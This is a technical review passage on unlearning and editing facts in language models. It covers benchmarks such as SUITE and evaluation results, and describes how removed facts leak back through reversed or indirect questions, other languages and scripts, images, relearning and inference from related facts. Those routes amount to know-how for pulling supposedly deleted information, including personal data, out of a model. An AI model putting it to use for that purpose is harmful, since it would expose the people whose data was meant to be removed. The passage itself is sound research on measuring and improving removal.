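Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others without controlling which ones, and a paraphrase of the original answer can become more likely. An edit avoids this by specifying the new answer, but the model then states something false and may add further false details. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. When someone asks for their personal data to be deleted, a confident false statement about them could be worse than the original statement.

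Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, propose replacing a fact's object with a refusal, such as a statement that the model does not know. They argue that a model trained to follow instructions should respond this way when asked about something it has never seen. This gives the developer control over the output, but a refusal may only suppress the fact rather than remove it.

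Methods that only make an answer less likely can also produce falsehoods. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts about the singer Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal arrangement that gave others control of her affairs. When asked about a well-known incident from 2007, models treated with GradDiff and NPO generated false, damaging stories instead of the real one.

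### Scoring an edit

Researchers have often scored edits by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word of the new answer from the correct words before it. Suppose the new answer is "West Reading" and the model would have begun with "Lancaster". The tester marks the first word wrong but still supplies "West", and the model gets credit if it then predicts "Reading". In ordinary use, the model would have continued from "Lancaster" and given a different answer.

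Teacher forcing, which supplies the first words of the expected answer, makes edits that replace a fact look more successful than they are. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual scoring with a more realistic test of single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. ROME's success rate fell from 96.4 to 74.1 per cent on one set of questions and from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent on another. Teacher forcing is a stricter test of removal than of replacement, because supplying the first words of a deleted answer makes it easier for the model to complete.

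Evaluation is slowly moving toward free generation. *EtCon* (2025) has the model reason step by step and write a full reply, which a second model judges. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure. *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing for its main results, but adds a test of free generation after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. In that test, the model gave the new answer to 99.6 per cent of the original prompts but only 61.6 per cent of rephrased prompts.

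None of these scores measures whether the old fact is still in the weights. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) raises this objection to judging edits only by the text the edited model produces. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined models that had only appeared to forget and found that some components that control attention were still active for the removed information.

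### The Challenger experiment

Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark, SUITE, to test whether removal of a fact extends to other ways of asking for it. One of its four topics is the Challenger disaster, which they divided into 25 facts. For each fact, they wrote three kinds of question:

- A direct question names the topic and asks for the detail: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
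- A reversed question supplies the detail and asks for the topic: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- An indirect question avoids the name, for example by asking how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

Each question had 15 wordings, made up of 10 paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the wordings for training and another those for testing. A fact counted as forgotten only if none of the test questions elicited it.

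Peleg and colleagues used the retain questions to test how far the damage spread. They graded related subjects into 16 levels of closeness, from other facts about the shuttle, through the Columbia disaster, to more distant topics. Other retain questions shared only the form of the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, or only a word with them, such as how deep Challenger Deep in the Pacific is.

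They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on a narrower dataset of direct forget questions and retain questions about related subjects. They then repeated the training with SUITE's data, which added reversed forget questions and a wider range of retain questions. Indirect questions appeared only in the test. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that could still be recovered with at least one question, so each fact counts for four percentage points. The last column shows the percentage of retain questions answered correctly.

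| Method | Training data | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 92 | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
| RMU | Narrow | 4 | 80 | 100 | 46.9 |
| RMU | SUITE | 8 | 68 | 96 | 49.8 |
| NPO | Narrow | 16 | 28 | 92 | 40.8 |
| NPO | SUITE | 8 | 12 | 0 | 39.8 |
| GradDiff | Narrow | 0 | 12 | 8 | 23.8 |
| GradDiff | SUITE | 4 | 4 | 0 | 45.2 |
| JensUn++ | Narrow | 0 | 0 | 4 | 47.1 |
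| JensUn++ | SUITE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

With the narrow data, direct questions still recovered 4 per cent of the facts after RMU, while reversed questions recovered all of the facts. After NPO, direct questions recovered 16 per cent and reversed questions 92 per cent. A test that used only direct questions would have made both methods look largely successful.

Better training data fixed most of this for NPO, whose figure for reversed questions fell to zero, but RMU's was still 96 per cent. RMU may have trained the model to react to the name rather than the facts. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever a prompt contained "Challenger" capitalised, but not in lower case. Reversed and indirect questions leave the name out, so they would not set off that reaction. This explanation does not account for why training on reversed questions helped RMU so little.

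The reversed figures probably overstate how much of each fact survived. Only two space shuttles broke apart in flight, so a model could guess "Challenger" without having stored the figure of 73 seconds, and asking in 15 wordings gives it several chances to guess right. Peleg and colleagues had no model trained without the topic, so they could not measure how often guessing would succeed. Guessing helps less with the indirect questions, where the answer is still the detail itself, and RMU failed those too.

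Training on the narrow data mostly damaged the model's knowledge of the shuttle itself. Before treatment, the model correctly answered 44 per cent of questions about Challenger that were unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Afterwards, it answered none of them with RMU, GradDiff or JensUn++, and 16 per cent with NPO. On the next five levels of closeness, the model treated with RMU scored 37.6 per cent, slightly above the untreated model's 36.0. The narrow data included no harmless questions about the shuttle, so nothing in it trained the model to keep answering them.

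SUITE's data reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. In a later test, Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another. The average score on facts closest to the target fell from 44.0 per cent to 38.7 with JensUn++, 24.0 with NPO and 17.3 with GradDiff.

JensUn++, the paper's own method, performed best in these tests. It trains the model to refuse the forget questions, even when the reply already contains part of the old answer, and to match the untreated model's predictions on the retain questions. After all four topics had been unlearned, 3 per cent of the facts were still recoverable with JensUn++, compared with 29 per cent with NPO. The researchers tuned every method's settings on the Challenger topic, so the results for that topic alone may somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

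### Other languages and scripts

The same test included questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other tricks, which recovered at most 2 per cent more of the facts. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, whose benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models invented facts in one language, removed the facts in that language, and then changed the language of the question, the answer or both.

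They compared each treated model with a reference trained without the facts:

$$\text{removal} = \frac{p_{\text{trained}} - p_{\text{treated}}}{p_{\text{trained}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the right answer under teacher forcing. If *p* were 0.90 in the trained model, 0.30 after treatment and 0.10 in the reference, removal would be (0.90 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 75 per cent. To compare methods fairly, the researchers stopped each one once it had removed about 95 per cent in the language used for unlearning. The table shows the average percentage removed.

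| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0% |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1% |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0% |

GradDiff's figure of 110.5 means that it made the right answer less probable than in a model that had never learned the fact. After RMU, more than a third of the original training's effect survived when both question and answer were in another language. The typical leak is modest, because learning a fact raised the probability of the right answer by an average of only 0.09 with both in another language, compared with 0.82 in the original language. But in the worst language for each model, RMU left an average of 75 per cent of the effect.

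A model can still answer a question about a removed fact when the question is written in a different alphabet. In one example, researchers removed the genre in which an invented author writes, using Hindi questions in Roman letters and answers in Hindi's own script. For a question in Roman letters, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's own script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

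Wording also affected how accessible the removed answer was within English. After removal, the right answer had a probability of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me the full name of the author" and 0.621 when it was a reordered "What is" question. Across three families of models, paraphrases that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "would", left the answer most accessible.

Removing a fact in every language would close these gaps, but Skow and colleagues found that this did more damage to retained facts and to the models' ability to write in other languages. They instead chose a few languages whose internal representations best match those of the other languages. Compared with uniform selection of the same number of languages, this reduced how much of the removed facts remained in the other languages by 8 to 27 per cent.

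### From text to pictures

Users can ask a model that accepts images about a person by showing a picture instead of giving a name. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two families of models could recognise from either a name or a picture. They trained models to forget facts about these subjects using either text alone or text with pictures, then tested the models with questions that identified the subjects by name and by picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B after NPO with all weights trainable.

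| Material used for removal | Questions in text | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text alone | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Text with pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Removing facts with text-only training lowered accuracy on text questions by 35 points but on picture questions by only 12. Removing them with pictures carried over better to the other format, lowering accuracy on text questions by 22 points. After text-only training with NPO, one model replied that it did not know exactly where Taylor Swift was born. But when shown her picture and asked where the person was born, it correctly answered "West Reading".

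Even the best result in the table leaves almost half of the answers correct, so removal was incomplete in both forms. The comparison is still informative because Liu and colleagues found that all four methods they tried worked less well in the form not used in training.

### What makes a fact hard to remove

Facts are harder to remove when the model saw them more often in training. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, giving one group of people ten times as many biographies as the others. They then used gradient ascent to remove where people worked, training only on questions and answers. Accuracy on the questions fell below 20 per cent for both groups. But when given the start of a biography to complete, the smallest model scored about 20 points higher on people from the group with more biographies.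 Larger models also failed the questions but kept even more of their ability to complete the biographies.

The researchers found a similar effect for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared near each other, then compared a group of frequent pairs with a group at least 100 times less common. The frequent facts were harder to remove. In some cases the model stopped giving the right answer but could still judge it true almost as well as before. Frequent facts about the real world may differ from rare ones in other ways, so the experiment with invented people is stronger evidence that frequency itself matters.

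A fact can be salient, or prominent, in a model through repetition, but also through many links to other things the model has learned. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, 2025) scored facts by this entanglement and compared the scores with what leaked after removal. With the method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, more entangled facts leaked more, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33. With gradient ascent and a KL retain loss, they leaked less, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in leakage between facts. Whether salience makes a fact harder or easier to remove therefore depends on the method.

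The effect of a removal method also depends on the stage of training at which the model learned the fact. Li and colleagues compared real-world facts that Llama-2-7B learned in its original training with details of invented contracts that it learned in fine-tuning. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge.

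| Method | Original training: removed facts | Original training: retained facts | Fine-tuning: removed facts | Fine-tuning: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GradDiff | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

AlphaEdit did better than GradDiff on facts from the original training, but on the contracts it destroyed much of what the model should have kept. ROME, designed for one fact at a time, ruined the model's answers in both cases. The contracts are also more alike than assorted facts about the world, so the difference in results may be partly due to the content as well as the stage of training.

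Finally, the wording of a fact during training affects how well it can be removed. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts in different forms. When each fact appeared in several paraphrases, removal did less damage for the same amount of forgetting. Training on paraphrases matched or beat training on a single wording in 44 of 48 comparisons.

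That seems to conflict with the finding about frequency, because Krishnan and colleagues also varied the wording of their repeated biographies. But they included extra biographies for only some people, whereas Wu and colleagues paraphrased every fact, including those meant to stay. Paraphrasing may have helped partly by making the retained facts harder to disrupt, not only by making the targets easier to remove.

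Facts that shared a passage with others were much harder to separate. Wu and colleagues embedded facts in short biographies and tried to remove some facts about a person but not others. Most scores were close to 0.5, which means that the model lost the target facts and the facts it should keep at the same rate. Writing each fact as its own sentence within the passage raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14, and removing every fact about a person raised them by 0.02 to 0.13. Real articles and biographies usually mix facts together, so deleting one detail about someone may be harder to do cleanly than deleting all of them.

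### Whether methods change the right weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights hold a fact. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would hold which facts. They continued training models of one and seven billion weights on ordinary text mixed with the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. When the training text concerned someone in a group, only that group's weights could change.

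They then removed the details of people in three of the groups and scored how precisely each method targeted the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target groups shows more sign of the removal than one chosen randomly from elsewhere. A perfect method scores 1, and one that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. They also tested an "oracle", a version of GradDiff that could change only the target weights.

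For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515 and the oracle 0.915, yet SimNPO was almost as effective as the oracle at stopping the model from giving the addresses. AlphaEdit, which is supposed to locate facts before changing them, was no more precise than SimNPO and removed less.

A method that scrambled every weight equally would destroy the addresses and still score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 does not prove that they survived. Boglioni and colleagues therefore tested relearning by fine-tuning the treated models on other people's details, then asking for each removed address up to 200 times. Many addresses came back after AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after the oracle. Precision seems to help removal last, but SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences, so imprecise removal can sometimes last too.

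Boglioni and colleagues accept that a fact may have no compact location in the model, so the oracle's advantage may not be available in practice. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to particular weights from the start.

### A standard for removing a fact

A fact is more than any one question about it, so a test of removal has to cover a range of requests. Let *Q* be all the requests that could draw out a fact, including reversed questions, true-or-false judgements, other languages and scripts, and pictures. Let *p*(*q*) be the chance that a model's freely written reply to request *q* reveals the fact. A strict standard would be

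$$\max_{q \in Q} \left[\, p_{\text{treated}}(q) - p_{\text{reference}}(q) \,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where the reference is a model that never learned the fact and ε is a small tolerance. The maximum matters because an average would hide a case like the Hindi question, where one script is closed and the other wide open. Subtracting the reference matters because some answers are easy to guess, as with the shuttle. Nobody can try every request, so a tester has to sample *Q* and include forms that the removal method did not train on.

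Meeting this standard would show that the model no longer expresses the fact. To show that the weights no longer hold it, the inequality should also hold after both models have had the same brief training on related data. The model should still answer questions about neighbouring facts, such as the year in which Challenger first flew, although it may be able to work out the missing fact from some of them. There is usually no reference model for facts from a large model's original training, but similar facts that the model was not trained on could serve as controls, as unseen passages do in tests of memorisation.

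## Facts that can be worked out from other facts

A model that has lost a fact may still hold others that imply it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it still states that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer the removed fact. Indirect questions like those in SUITE detect some of these leaks. But a user can also collect the supporting facts one at a time and do the reasoning elsewhere, so the treated model never has to state the conclusion.

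### A family tree

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, study this problem with family relationships. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. With an invented sister, Nora, added to their example, the model might still hold three sets of facts that each imply the removed one:

- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier.
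- Nora's mother is Camila, and Wyatt's sister is Nora.

The inferences assume that the family has no stepchildren or half-siblings. To block all of them, the developer must remove the target and at least one fact from every line, four facts in total. There are four ways to choose them. One removes Wyatt's father and sister, so every lost fact concerns Wyatt. Another removes Camila's marriage and Nora's mother, two facts that do not mention him.

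Wu and colleagues call removal that blocks every such inference deep unlearning. Let *K* be the facts the model holds, *U* the facts a method removes and *R* a set of rules. The deductive closure Ω contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them when the rules are applied repeatedly. A method deeply unlearns the fact *k* if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

A set of removed facts is minimal if putting any of them back would make *k* derivable again. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. A method can have high recall and still fail. If it removed the target and the facts identifying Wyatt's mother and father, its recall would be 75 per cent, but the target could still be derived from the facts about Nora.

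Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. The table shows the accuracy that remained once recall had reached 80 per cent. The task vector method trains a copy of the model intensively on the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

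| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | *Who's Harry Potter?* method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, removing one fact also removed 23 per cent of the others. The losses were heaviest among family relationships, the facts most like the target. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage.

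The methods received only the target fact, with no list of supporting facts and no retain set. Any supporting facts they removed were therefore a side effect, so it is not surprising that they removed other facts too. The experiment shows that deep unlearning does not happen by itself, but it does not show what a method could do if it knew which facts to remove.

### Support that falls short of proof

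Facts about the real world seldom follow from one another as neatly as family relationships do. Wei and colleagues therefore measured how strongly a model's remaining knowledge suggests a removed fact. They used a large public database to select 200 facts that each model held, and asked the treated model about related facts up to three steps away. A second model, o4-mini, scored from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the removed fact from the related facts that the treated model still affirmed. If the score fell from 4 to 1, removal would count as 75 per cent effective.

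In most settings, removal looked at least a fifth less effective by this measure than when the model was asked directly about the target. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because they started from scores near zero. A more informative case is a version of NPO that trained a small set of added weights in Llama-3-8B. Its effectiveness fell from 69.0 to 58.5 per cent, while the model's answers about neighbouring facts remained 94 per cent unchanged.

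One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's outputs still linked the firm to a property company and confirmed that this company owned the building. These two facts make the removed fact a good guess but do not prove it. Facts held with low confidence also helped in inferring removed facts, and leaving them out made removal look more effective. The scoring model could use only the facts supplied, whereas a real user could add outside knowledge, so the test may understate how much can be inferred.

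### Cutting the routes at least cost

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a method that looks for the supporting facts and removes as few as it can. It works with any of the usual unlearning methods and has three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from the target's subject, the method asks the model for related facts and notes the people, places and things in its replies. It also reads likely names from the model's internal activations, which can reveal connections missing from the replies. It then checks each connection with the model and repeats the process until it reaches the target's object or a length limit.
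2. **Select.** A second model judges whether the facts along each route really support the target. Multiple-choice questions measure how confidently the original model holds each fact, and the method discards routes that contain a fact the model does not hold.
3. **Sever.** The remaining facts form a graph, with people and things as points and facts as the links between them. The method finds the cheapest set of links whose removal breaks every route from subject to object.

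The cost of removing a fact *t* is the model's confidence in it, *u*(*t*). If 𝒦 is the collection of all sets that break every route, the method chooses

$$C^{*} = \arg\min_{C \in \mathcal{K}} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

and adds the target itself to the forget set.

Suppose the fact to be removed is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in *Harry Potter*, are siblings. A model could work this out from their shared father, Arthur, or their shared mother, Molly. In this invented example, the model's confidence in Ron's link is 0.95 for Arthur and 0.90 for Molly, and its confidence in Ginny's is 0.80 and 0.70. Removing both of Ginny's links blocks both routes with the smallest total confidence removed, 1.50, compared with 3.35 for removing all four links. The model can then still name Ron's parents but not Ginny's.

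A model's confidence in a fact is a rough guide to that fact's value. Models are often less confident about obscure facts than famous ones, so removing the facts with the lowest confidence may delete information that is hard to find elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The targets were the 100 facts about *Harry Potter* with the most supporting routes. Adding the cut raised the number of facts to remove from 100 to about 235, while adding all the support the search found raised it to between 616 and 639. The table gives results for NPO with a retain loss. A support score of 100 means every tested route is broken, and the other columns show the percentage of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

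| Facts removed | Qwen: support broken | Qwen: neighbours unchanged | Gemma: support broken | Gemma: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 55.5 | 94.8 | 38.7 | 92.6 |
| Targets and cut | 88.3 | 89.1 | 58.3 | 84.4 |
| Targets and all support | 94.7 | 61.3 | 99.9 | 19.6 |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the effect of removing all the supporting facts, with much less damage to neighbouring answers. The difference in damage was smaller with gradient ascent, where 74.5 per cent of neighbouring answers stayed the same after the cut and 70.7 per cent after removing everything. These figures understate the damage because the neighbouring questions leave out each target's own supporting facts, so they would not count the loss of who Ginny's parents are.

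Part of the benefit came from using more training examples. When Wang and colleagues expanded the target-only forget set for Qwen to the same 236 examples, the support score for NPO with a retain loss rose from 55.5 to 71.6, about half the improvement that the cut produced. Across the five methods they tried, the extra examples accounted for between a third and three-quarters of the gain. The method also became less effective with more targets. The average support score fell from 99 with 50 targets to 92 with 100 and 73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the routes.

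The support score counts a route to the target fact as broken if the model gets one of the route's facts wrong in a multiple-choice question. It does not measure whether someone could still reconstruct the target. The model may also fail one kind of question about a supporting fact but answer another kind correctly, as it can with the target itself.

### Evidence scattered across many documents

Preventing a model from inferring a fact by removing the premises requires a manageable number of identifiable premises. But models can also infer a fact from thousands of pieces of evidence, none of which comes close to implying it on its own. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning and introduces a way to test for it. "Out-of-context" means that the evidence appears only in training, not in the prompt.

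The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, and the distances contained random errors. After about 5,000 examples per coded city, the model named the right city, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, so it had probably worked out the cities during training.

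A minimum cut would help little here. Three exact distances are generally enough to fix a point on a globe, so removing thousands of examples could still leave enough for a good reasoner to identify the city. The experiment did not establish how few examples GPT-3.5 needed. No document states that City 50337 is Paris, so a search for documents that state this fact would also find nothing to remove.

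In another task, models had to work out from individual coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. Twenty-two of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4 gave probabilities that favoured the right answer. But the models were unreliable on harder tasks, and the researchers had designed the training data to make each inference possible. Treutlein and colleagues did the work because models might piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, but they thought models of the time were unlikely to do so.

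Later work found that models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained only to make certain choices, such as always taking the risky option, could sometimes report that they tended to take risks. For exact wording, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models retrained without certain sequences could still complete some of them word for word.

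### When an edit should change other facts

Knowledge editing has the reverse problem. Removing a fact means finding the other facts that support it, whereas editing a fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's team, it should also change the league he plays in, but not who his mother is. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Some later papers use the term differently. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024), it means unwanted damage to other facts.

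Cohen and colleagues tested whether the consequences of an edited fact changed and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. They counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. When ROME failed, the model usually gave a new wrong answer or none, and gave the old answer only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models generally do worse on questions that require more steps of reasoning.

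Beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better than changing the model's weights. On a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, it beat the weight-editing method ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. The model could often work out what followed from a fact in its prompt when changing its weights did not produce the same result.

The right consequences of an edit are not always clear. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) compare editing to belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Denying a true fact usually leaves many possibilities. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places, and there would be little reason to prefer one.

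One classical theory recommends giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but philosophers have not agreed on how to choose them. The minimum cut is one way to choose, with the model's confidence as the measure of value. Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on generated facts and compared its edits with the conclusions of an ideal reasoner that followed the rules of probability. The model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's.

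### Where to stop

If a developer removes only the stated fact, people can often derive it from the facts that remain. Removing everything that supports it also removes facts that nobody asked to remove and that may be useful or public. The minimum cut reduces this loss, but in the Weasley example, hiding the sibling relationship always requires removing something true about Ron's or Ginny's parents.

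Researchers have proposed several limits. Wu and colleagues consider only inferences from a fixed list of rules, which gives a precise answer but ignores suggestive evidence. Wei and colleagues set a maximum for how strongly the remaining facts may support the target. Their test also stops after three steps, on the grounds that many reasoning tasks need only a few. Both limits are adjustable, but neither determines how much support is acceptable for a home address or a medical diagnosis.

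Peleg and colleagues argue that the facts chosen for retention determine what a method removes, so a benchmark should specify in detail which facts to keep and which to remove. This makes some conflicts visible in advance. For example, if Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father are both on the protected list, no method can keep both facts and also prevent Wyatt's relationship to Camila from being worked out. The only options are to stop protecting one of those facts or to accept that the relationship can be derived.

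The purpose of the request can also determine whether to remove the supporting facts. If the goal is untraining, removing them would be over-forgetting when a model retrained without the listed documents could still derive the fact. Deep unlearning makes sense only when the goal is to keep people from getting the fact from the model at all. Even then, it achieves little if the supporting facts are easy to find elsewhere.

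### Whether better reasoning makes it worse

A better reasoner can find more ways to work out a removed fact from the same remaining facts. Wei and colleagues therefore define success relative to the reasoning power of the person or system trying to recover the fact. When they compared o4-mini with three doctoral students, the model sometimes found routes through 50 to 100 related facts that the students had missed, though it also missed some that they found. A treated model could therefore pass a test with one judge and fail it with a stronger one, even if its weights stayed the same. Stronger models may also infer more during training, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*.

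Some evidence points in the other direction. In the family experiment, three of the four methods generally kept more of the other facts in the two larger models at the same recall. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts better, which helps removal spread to the supporting facts. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that ROME's edits carried over to related facts better in larger models. But neither experiment separated the effect of reasoning ability from the effects of size and training data, and spreading a change through the weights is different from drawing conclusions afterwards.

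Once every valid deduction of a fact is blocked, no reasoner can prove it from what remains. Weaker evidence may remain, but it justifies only so much confidence, however well the reasoner combines it. Stronger reasoners therefore mainly threaten removals that looked complete because the testers had missed a way to infer the fact.

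## Concepts and whole subjects

Blocking every inference to a single fact means dealing with a limited number of other facts. A concept has no such list. People who want a model to lose the concept of a koala could mean any of three things:

- Nobody can get facts about koalas from the model.
- Nobody can tell from the model's activations that a text or picture is about koalas.
- Nobody can get the model to produce a koala, for instance by drawing one.

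Suppose a model handles both text and pictures, and its developer trains it to refuse every question about koalas. If it refuses reliably, it meets the first standard. It fails the second, because it can only refuse those questions if its activations distinguish them from questions about wombats. It may also fail the third by drawing a koala when a user asks for a picture of "a grey marsupial with big round ears asleep in a eucalyptus tree". Conversely, a model whose image generation has been damaged might be unable to draw a koala but still able to explain what koalas eat.

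Taken literally, the last two standards require more than never having learned the concept. A model that had never encountered koalas would still process the word "koala" differently from "wombat", and could probably draw something close to a koala from a detailed description. Each standard therefore needs a comparison with such a model, which is the reference for unlearning in the narrow sense, or a substitute for one.

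### Facts that the model lists itself

The first standard fits the definition in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, where a concept is an entity together with every triplet that names it. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues turn this definition into a requirement. Let *U* be the set of triplets, *M*(*x*) the model's reply to a prompt *x*, and *g* a procedure that lists the triplets a text states. For every prompt *x* and every triplet *t* in *U*,

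$$t \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; t \notin g(x \text{ followed by } M(x))$$

The reply must not add anything about the target that the prompt did not state. If someone asks "Who defeated Voldemort?" and the model replies "Harry Potter", the question and answer together contain a new triplet, so the model fails.

Nobody can check every prompt, so the researchers use two tests. In the first, they give the model a description with the target's name removed and ask it to supply the name. In the second, they give it the name and a relation, such as place of birth, and ask for the object of that relation.

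The method alternates between two kinds of forget text, triplets and whole descriptions, both written by the model. It prompts the model for triplets about the target, discards those that the original model does not confirm, and lowers the probability of each triplet's object when the target's name comes before it. It repeats the prompt in every round, so it next suppresses any facts the model still produces. For the descriptions, it lowers the probability of the original model's full answers to "Tell me about" the target.

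The table shows the results of removing knowledge of 30 real people, one at a time, from Mistral-7B. The tests used only questions that the model had answered correctly before removal, so the untreated model scores 100. The two baselines used Wikipedia text about each person.

| Method | Naming the target | Facts about the target | Naming others | Facts about others | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
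| Untreated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 45.0 |
| NPO, Wikipedia | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 31.4 | 57.1 |
| Gradient ascent, triplets only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 61.3 |
| Gradient ascent, descriptions only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 | 51.0 |
| Gradient ascent, both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |

Training on triplets alone removed most of what the model said when given a name, but the model could still name the person from a description four times out of five. Training on descriptions alone blocked recall in both directions but badly damaged the model's knowledge of other people. Combining the two preserved much more of that knowledge, although the model still failed to name other people in 30 per cent of cases. The researchers chose the best number of training rounds for each person, so all the results look somewhat better than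 they should.

The triplets the method collected covered only 38 per cent of the test facts the model had known about a person. Prompting for each of a fixed list of relations raised coverage to 88 per cent. This more complete forget set made removal more precise, raising accuracy on facts about other people from 84.0 to 89.1 per cent.

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the facts listed for removal (the forget set) differ from those the model has learned. Someone who asks a company to remove their data cannot see which details the model learned, so the request may omit some of these and include others it never learned. The researchers recreated this with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They taught Llama-2-7B-chat ten facts about each author, then requested removal of five, either alone or with five facts the model had not been taught. The table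 gives the average probability of the right answer after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| Forget set | Learned, requested | Learned, not requested | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learned facts | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Learned and unlearned facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

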